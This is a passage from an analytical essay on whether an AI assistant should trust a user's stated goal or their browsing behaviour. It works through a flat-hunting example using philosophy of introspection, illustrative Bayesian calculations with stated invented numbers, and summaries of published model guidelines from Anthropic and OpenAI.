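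*Does confabulation pose a threat to first-person authority?* adds that people can close the gap by changing what they do or by taking back what they said, and that they lose authority if they systematically do neither. Two weeks of browsing is a short time to judge this, particularly if nobody has pointed out the conflict to the flat-hunter. A year of rejecting every quiet flat while still insisting on quiet would be stronger evidence of lost authority.

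### The case that people interpret their own goals too

The distinction between causes and goals matters less if people have no direct access to either. Carruthers (2011) argues that we know our own beliefs, decisions and intentions by interpretation, using the same mental faculty we use to work out what other people think. This faculty relies on what we can sense, which in our own case includes our behaviour, as well as mental images and inner speech that nobody else can observe.

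The flat-hunter might hear themselves think "somewhere quiet would be lovely" and take this to mean that they want a quiet street, just as a friend would on hearing them say it. We rarely notice that we are interpreting our thoughts. Carruthers thinks the faculty works as if it had direct access to its owner's mind, so it stops at the first plausible interpretation.

His main example concerns what people think now, so it can't be dismissed as another mistake about causes. Experimenters persuade students who oppose an increase in tuition fees to write an essay in favour of it. Some students believe they had little choice, while others sign a statement that they are writing freely. The two groups usually argue equally well, but only those who signed then report weaker opposition to the increase, or even support for it. The shift is often large, even on issues that people consider important.

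The order of the questions also affects the answers. If the experimenters first ask how important the issue is, students say it matters little, though weeks earlier they said it mattered a lot. They then report that they oppose the increase as much as ever.

Carruthers's explanation is that the students feel bad about freely arguing for something harmful and choose whichever answer relieves the feeling. If they were aware of their real opinion as they answered, they would know they were lying, which should make them feel worse, but they feel better. He concludes that asking them directly about an ordinary belief doesn't give them access to it, even though they have just written about the subject.

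Some philosophers reply that people know some of their own attitudes directly and work out others by interpretation. Carruthers responds that these philosophers must then explain when people do each, and that nobody has given an explanation that fits all the evidence. If direct access ever works, it should have worked for the students. This is a serious challenge to anyone who relies on the flat-hunter's sincerity, because "I want a quiet street" might be an answer that eases some discomfort and still feel to the speaker like plain self-knowledge.

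Andreotta denies that people's errors form the patterns Carruthers finds in them. Fiala and Nichols (2009), in *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection*, object that people who confabulate about themselves typically have low confidence, unlike people who seem to be introspecting. The 2005 choice blindness study is a problem for this objection, because participants sounded as confident about swapped choices as about real ones.

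Moran's view suggests another reply. The students may have made up their minds when the experimenters asked, and then truthfully reported a new opinion. Carruthers considers this unlikely, because he sees no plausible way for a question to produce a new belief in these circumstances. But if people can form a belief by answering a question, the experimenters' question could have produced one. The effect of question order still favours Carruthers, since the order has no bearing on whether fees should rise. Asking the students again a month later would help distinguish the two explanations, because a new opinion should outlast the discomfort.

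Even if Carruthers is right, it doesn't follow that stated goals are weak evidence of what people want (step 4). He accepts that people's reports of their attitudes are generally reliable. *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' The Opacity of Mind*, a review of his book, points out that his theory is compatible with people knowing their own minds better than they know other people's, though having more evidence about themselves doesn't guarantee better conclusions. An assistant that infers a goal from a shortlist is also interpreting, and it can't hear the user's inner speech.

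The theory also exempts some of what we ordinarily call wanting. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Carruthers thinks people know their current feelings of wanting or liking without interpretation. A flat-hunter standing outside a loud bar would know directly that they want to get away from the noise, but would have to interpret themselves to know that they intend to live somewhere quiet.

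### One stated goal, two explanations

Suppose the flat-hunter freely agrees to leave the city centre so that their partner can live nearer work. That evening, the assistant asks what they want from the new flat, and they say "a quiet street". Over the next two weeks, they mostly shortlist flats near bars.

Carruthers could explain the answer in the same way as the students' answers about fees. The flat-hunter felt uneasy about giving up the city centre, and saying that they wanted quiet made the agreement feel better. If so, the shortlist may show that they still want nightlife. A follower of Moran could say that the flat-hunter thought about the move and decided in favour of quiet, and Strijbos and de Bruin could add that old habits are still guiding the clicks. Both explanations treat the speaker as sincere and predict the same shortlist, so two more weeks of similar browsing wouldn't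 decide between them. Other evidence could:

| Evidence | Suggests an answer that eased discomfort | Suggests a goal the person holds |
|---|---|---|
| What they said before the agreement | They never mentioned noise | They had complained about noise for months |
| Their answer on another day, with the questions in a different order | They say the street hardly matters | They still put quiet first |
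| Their response to a flat with a silent bedroom on a busy street | They can't say whether it would suit them | They can say, and the answer fits their reasons for wanting quiet |
| What they do after learning that most of the shortlisted flats are near bars | They keep asking for quiet and adding flats near bars | They remove those flats |

Old complaints about noise would be the most useful evidence, because the agreement can't have caused them. Their absence would mean less, since someone who lives on a quiet street has nothing to complain about. The reaction to the shortlist is harder to interpret. If the flat-hunter said "I suppose I do like being near bars" and dropped the goal, their words would then match their behaviour, but this wouldn't show whether they had been wrong about themselves two weeks earlier or had since changed their mind.

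Repeating the question may also influence the answer. If self-descriptions shape what people later do, the flat-hunter may become more committed to "quiet" each time they say it. A consistent fifth answer could then be partly a result of the first four, so the assistant would learn more from one well-timed question and a record of what the person said before it asked.

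## How an assistant can weigh a stated goal against behaviour

The flat-hunter's assistant doesn't have to choose between the statement and the shortlist. It can treat both as evidence and work out how far each should change its opinion. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence comes in, is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

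Odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a goal mean a probability of 4/5, or 80%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the person had one goal, divided by its probability if they had the other.

Suppose the flat-hunter cares most about either quiet or being close to bars and restaurants. The assistant starts with no opinion, so the odds are 1 to 1. It then sees that six of the eight flats on the shortlist are near bars and restaurants.

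### Six flats out of eight

People who put quiet first may still shortlist some flats near nightlife. Let's say each flat they pick has a 0.4 chance of being near nightlife, compared with 0.7 for people who put location first. These probabilities and the ones that follow are made up for illustration.

| One pick | Probability if quiet matters most | Probability if location does | Ratio in favour of location |
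|---|---|---|---|
| Near nightlife | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.75 |
| Somewhere else | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The assistant multiplies the ratios for all eight picks:

1.75⁶ × 0.5² = 28.72 × 0.25 = 7.18

The shortlist favours location over quiet by about 7.2 to 1. If the assistant had no other evidence, it should put the chance that quiet mattered most at only 12%.

But the flat-hunter also said that it did. Suppose 60% of people who put quiet first would say this, and 15% of people who put location first would sincerely say it too. The statement is then four times as likely under the quiet goal:

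odds for quiet = 1 × 4 / 7.18 = 0.56

probability = 0.56 / (1 + 0.56) = 36%

Someone who thinks introspection tells people very little about their goals would use a ratio much closer to 1. If 55% of people who put quiet first would say they do, and 45% of the others would say the same, the ratio is only 1.22. The odds for quiet are then 1.22 / 7.18 = 0.17, a probability of 15%. The argument about introspection here is about whether the assistant should use a ratio of 4 or 1.22.

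What the assistant assumes about the clicks matters at least as much. Suppose the site lists nightlife flats first, and people tend to pick what they see first. This might raise the chance that someone who wants quiet picks a nightlife flat from 0.4 to 0.55. The ratio from the shortlist becomes:

(0.7 / 0.55)⁶ × (0.3 / 0.45)² = 4.25 × 0.444 = 1.89

The flat-hunter has said and done the same things as before, but the picks now favour location by only 1.89 to 1. The statement still favours quiet by the original 4 to 1, so the odds for quiet are 4 / 1.89 = 2.12, a probability of 68%.

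The page order would presumably also tempt people who put location first. Raising their figure from 0.7 to 0.8 to allow for this hardly changes the answer, because the two picks away from nightlife then become stronger evidence against location coming first.

### What the calculation takes for granted

Multiplying the eight ratios assumes that the picks are independent once we know the goal, so that each adds new evidence. Often they won't be. If the flat-hunter found most of the nightlife flats in one search on one evening, the eight picks might count as only four independent ones, three near nightlife and one elsewhere. The shortlist would then favour location by 2.7 to 1, and the probability for quiet would be 60%.

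The calculation also assumes that the statement and the picks are independent once we know the goal. But a flat-hunter who has told an assistant to look for quiet streets may leave that search to the assistant and browse for other kinds of flat themselves. Their shortlist would then be quite likely to include nightlife flats even if quiet mattered most to them, so 0.4 would be too low.

The starting odds of 1 to 1 were also a choice. If the assistant had good reason to think that three in four of its users put quiet first, the answer would rise from 36% to 63%. But if that figure came from what users say they want, the assistant would need to avoid counting the same kind of evidence twice.

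| Assumptions | Picks (location to quiet) | Statement (quiet to location) | Probability that quiet matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 7.2 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 36% |
| Statement nearly uninformative | 7.2 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 15% |
| Nightlife flats listed first | 1.9 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 68% |
| Eight picks worth only four | 2.7 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 60% |
| Listings don't show noise, so picks reveal nothing about it | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

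The rule also can't identify a goal that the assistant left out. If the person cares most about rent, and the cheap flats happen to be near bars, both goals in the example are wrong, but the calculation will still divide 100% of the probability between them.

A developer could improve on invented numbers by surveying earlier users after they had moved, much as Kleinberg and colleagues proposed for clicks. But the developer would then be using some people's self-reports to decide how far to trust other people's behaviour, which wouldn't satisfy someone who distrusts self-reports altogether.

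Because the inputs are guesses, the range from 15% to 80% is more informative than any single figure in the table. An assistant this unsure should probably ask the flat-hunter a question before changing the search.

### When behaviour deserves more weight

Behaviour is strongest as evidence when someone has chosen many times, in varied circumstances, with real alternatives. Suppose the flat-hunter has rented four homes in ten years, in different cities and on different budgets, and each time chose a place near bars although quiet ones cost the same. Those four choices would be better evidence than a fortnight's shortlist.

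An assistant should also rely on behaviour only for questions that behaviour can answer. A long run of choices can show how much extra rent someone will pay for another room, a figure they may never have worked out. Behaviour can also show someone's habits. Wilson and Dunn cite studies in which friends' judgments of someone's personality predicted that person's behaviour better than the person's own judgments did. The friends had probably learned from watching. People rarely find out that their friends see them differently, partly because they assume others see them as they see themselves, and partly because their friends are polite.

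People can also be wrong about what they will do. Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, used an American survey that in 2016 asked people under 65 how likely they were to be working two years later, depending on their health. The 2018 round recorded their health and whether they were working. Respondents' predictions implied that poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. The effect estimated from what people actually did was smaller than predicted. It was larger for people in their fifties than for those closer to retirement.

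People whose health fails may already have differed from other people, for instance in how much they valued leisure. Méango and colleagues therefore used each person's predictions to adjust for such differences. The adjusted estimates stayed close to those from behaviour alone, so the predictions were probably the main problem. This conclusion assumes that people's answers captured the differences that mattered.

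When someone says "I'd stop working if I got ill", an assistant predicting what they will do has reason to rely less on that statement than on the record of what people did when they got ill. The record gives less reason to doubt that the person would want to stop, since some people may have carried on working because they needed the money.

### When the person's word deserves more weight

Someone buying their first home has no earlier purchases for an assistant to learn from, but the assistant can ask about options the person has never had or that don't exist yet. Méango and colleagues count this among the main advantages of asking, and they cite several studies in which carefully designed questions helped predict what people later chose. Economists long dismissed such questions because people often don't do what they say they will, but this attitude is changing.

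Past behaviour, even when the record is long and consistent, is also little help in judging whether someone intends to change. Smokers buy cigarettes most days whether or not they want to stop, so the likelihood ratio from their purchases is close to 1. A smoker who is trying to stop is much more likely to say "I'm trying to stop" than one who isn't, so the statement is better evidence than the purchases.

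People also have better evidence than an assistant about how they feel now. Even Wilson and Dunn accept that introspection shows people at least some of their current thoughts and feelings. If the flat-hunter says that music from the bar downstairs is giving them a headache, their two visits to that bar last month give the assistant little reason to doubt it.

A statement also deserves more weight when the assistant has seen only a few choices. With the original numbers and a 4-to-1 statement, the probability for quiet is 70% after one nightlife pick, 57% after two, and 43% after three. Three picks seem too few to outweigh what the person said. Treating each pick as 1.75-to-1 evidence is probably the mistake, since Chen and colleagues learned little about individual tastes even from six rated conversations per person. Choices made under tight constraints, such as a low budget, may be even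 weaker evidence.

### What happens when people give reasons

An assistant that notices the conflict might ask, "Why do you want a quiet street?" or "Why did you shortlist that one?" These questions can produce wrong answers, as the stocking study showed. They may also change the preference the assistant is trying to learn about.

Wilson and Dunn review experiments on people who analysed the reasons for their feelings. Analysing their reasons made people's evaluations of a product agree less with those of experts (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) and left people less satisfied with their choices (Wilson and colleagues, 1993). In other studies, people who had analysed their reasons became worse at predicting their own behaviour, and their stated feelings matched their later behaviour less closely. Sports fans also became worse at predicting basketball results.

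Wilson and Dunn explain these results with an extension of the 1977 theory: people come up with plausible reasons, then adopt, at least for a while, whatever attitude those reasons support. Suppose an assistant asks someone why they love a flat, and they can't name the real reasons. They might think of the small kitchen and the long commute, and decide that they don't like it much after all. The assistant might then record the new opinion as a correction, even though its own question produced it.

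The 1991 result is easier to dispute, because people are entitled to like things that experts don't. Less agreement with experts might mean that people had lost touch with what they enjoyed, or only that they had started using different criteria. Lower satisfaction is harder to dispute, since it measures people's choices by their own standard, although it is also a self-report.

The findings are less independent than their number suggests, because Wilson was an author of every paper the review cites for these effects except the basketball study. But separate research on letter preferences supports the same conclusion. People tend to prefer the letters in their own names, usually without realising it, and Koole and colleagues (2001) found that this preference disappeared when people considered their reasons for liking the letters.

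It may be harder to talk someone out of a goal they have held for years than out of liking a product. Some "why" questions also ask about a purpose rather than a cause. If the flat-hunter wants quiet for sleeping, a street with a noisy school may suit them, but if they want it for working from home, the school could be worse than a bar. The assistant needs to know which purpose they have, and it can ask "When do you most need it to be quiet?" without asking them to analyse themselves.

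### Better questions

The assistant could instead offer a concrete choice, such as asking the flat-hunter whether they would rather view a flat above a bar or a similar one on a quiet road for £80 more a month. Their answer would reflect how they weigh quiet against rent without requiring them to explain it.

Asking people to imagine a situation in detail may also help. Schultheiss and Brunstein (1999) compared how much people said they wanted power with a measure of the same motive that didn't involve asking them. The two were usually unrelated, but they matched closely in people who had first listened to a detailed recorded description of what they were about to do, such as playing a competitive video game, and imagined how it would make them feel. Wilson and Dunn call this suggestive evidence that people can sample a feeling in advance. The assistant might ask the flat-hunter to imagine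 being in the flat above the bar at midnight on a Friday, with the window open.

Several studies seem to show that people's statements match their later behaviour more closely when they focus on how they feel rather than why. But Silvia and Gendolla (2001) argue that this focus may simply make people want to be consistent. If so, a flat-hunter who dwells on how much they dislike noise might rule out flats near nightlife to match what they said, and the assistant would mistake this for proof that they had been right about their preference.

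Asking for probabilities across several options can reveal more than a single yes or no. Méango and colleagues describe two job-seekers who estimate how likely they would be to accept various jobs. One says 90% for every job, while the other says 90% when the wage is high and 10% otherwise. Both may be exaggerating their willingness to work, but we can still tell that only the second is sensitive to pay. The flat-hunter may likewise overstate how likely they are to rent anything, but the assistant can still learn from how far their estimate drops when a bar opens next door.

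The assistant can also show the person the pattern: "Six of the eight flats you saved are near bars. Do you want more like these, or should I keep to quiet streets?" This gives the flat-hunter a fact they may not have noticed and lets them decide what it means.

People work out what they like partly by observing what they do, and they can draw the wrong conclusion. In an example from Wilson and Dunn, someone on their fourth helping of clam dip may realise that they love it, or may wrongly conclude that they do when they are only eating it to please a grandmother who keeps offering it. In one experiment, researchers pressured people into collecting signatures for a petition against air pollution, and these people later inferred that they must feel especially strongly about the issue.

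In most studies of how people infer their feelings from their own behaviour, participants have reached false conclusions rather than discovered something true about themselves. Wilson and Dunn attribute this largely to study design, since it is much easier to induce people to do something and watch them misread it than to find people with a real liking they haven't noticed. These studies therefore don't show how often people would be misled in ordinary life. An assistant can reduce the risk by mentioning outside influences on the behaviour, as in "The site lists those flats first, so this may not mean much."

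Asking a good question helps a lot when the assistant is this uncertain. It puts the chance that the flat-hunter's goal is quiet at 36%, so its best guess is location, and that guess will be wrong 36% of the time. If the flat-hunter's answer to a new question is right 80% of the time, whichever goal they have, going by the answer cuts the chance of error to 20%. But the answer has to provide new evidence, and repeating the original question probably won't produce any, because the flat-hunter is likely to give the same answer whether or not it was right.

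### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models to do

Two leading AI developers publish documents about how their models should handle this sort of conflict. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, asks the company's Claude models to look beyond the literal request and consider people's "final goals" (the motives behind what they ask for) and "background desiderata" (standards they might not think to mention). It also asks the models to respect a user's right to make decisions about their own life.

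Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug, for example, probably wants the whole program to work. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to point out any other bugs it notices, but not necessarily to fix them. If Claude disagrees with how the user wants a bug fixed, it can say so, but should still try to fix it the user's way. The flat-hunter's assistant could likewise mention that a flat near the bars looks like a good match while continuing to search quiet streets.

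Anthropic warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tells it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It doesn't say how strong the evidence has to be before an assumption becomes reasonable. In its guidance on dependence, Anthropic gives some weight to stated goals. A person who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their own abilities.

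OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. A new section covers how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

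OpenAI also limits what models may do with these inferences. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, OpenAI considers it paternalistic for a model to secretly decide what users want deep down, and says a model should never confuse its prediction of a decision with the decision itself. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of someone comparing job offers. The model may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets them correct it.

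In another example, a user's wishes conflict over time. They have asked ChatGPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse, and later ask it to order a chocolate fondant. Clubic reports that ChatGPT should ask once, then place the order if the user confirms. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, it shouldn't ask at all, because that isn't the kind of order they were worried about.

Asking a single question before placing the order reminds the user of the help they had asked for and lets them decide which of their two requests should count. Refusing the order would take that decision away from them, though one question may not be enough to stop someone who asked for help because they can't trust themselves around a fondant.

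In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new version with the old and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that in many of the added examples, several considerations already settle the answer, so the examples give little guidance on hard cases. The job-offer and cupcake examples seem open to this criticism. Neither gives guidance for a case where a person has clearly said one thing and then spent two weeks apparently choosing another.

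These documents describe how developers want their models to behave, which may differ from what the models do. OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version of its guidelines, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Anthropic admits something similar about Claude.

### Evidence and permission

An assistant can use Bayes' rule to estimate what the flat-hunter wants, but not to determine whose decision it is. At 36% for quiet, the assistant should believe that location probably matters more. But the flat-hunter asked it to search quiet streets and hasn't withdrawn the request. The assistant would have no right to drop that request even if it were 95% confident that location matters more.

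OpenAI's rules for political questions sharply separate what users ask for from what the model predicts they would prefer. Clubic reports that, under these rules, ChatGPT should give both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision even to users who have said they are committed Democrats, unless they have explicitly asked for a partisan view. The model might correctly predict that some of these users would prefer the partisan version, but OpenAI wants them to ask for it.

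The gap between stated goals and behaviour matters more when an assistant can spend money or make commitments. In another of OpenAI's examples, a model booking a business trip to London must first propose limits, such as a $4,000 budget and 24 hours to finish. It must then stay within them, even if exceeding them would be in the user's interest. By the same logic, an assistant couldn't pay the deposit on a flat just because the user was obviously enthusiastic about it.

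OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, written before the October revision, gives one reason for this restraint. If models obeyed only the instructions that OpenAI thought were good for society, OpenAI would be settling moral questions for everyone, and it says it values people's autonomy too much to do that. The passage is about society's good rather than one person's, but an assistant that replaced users' stated goals with its own estimates would raise a similar worry on a smaller scale.

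An assistant can't ask permission for every inference. Nobody lists everything they want in a flat, and a person who had to approve each guess would be better off searching alone. It seems reasonable for the assistant to fill gaps in what someone has said without asking first, but to ask before overruling a statement. If someone wants a quiet street and the flats they shortlist all have large windows, the assistant can rank bright flats higher and say that it has done so, but it should ask before dropping the quiet street.

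The flat-hunter can also give the assistant more authority by saying, "Ignore what I told you and go by what I save." The assistant could then follow the shortlist even if it still suspected that quiet mattered more, because the person has chosen which evidence it should act on. They can withdraw that permission just as easily, as long as the assistant tells them what it is now searching for.
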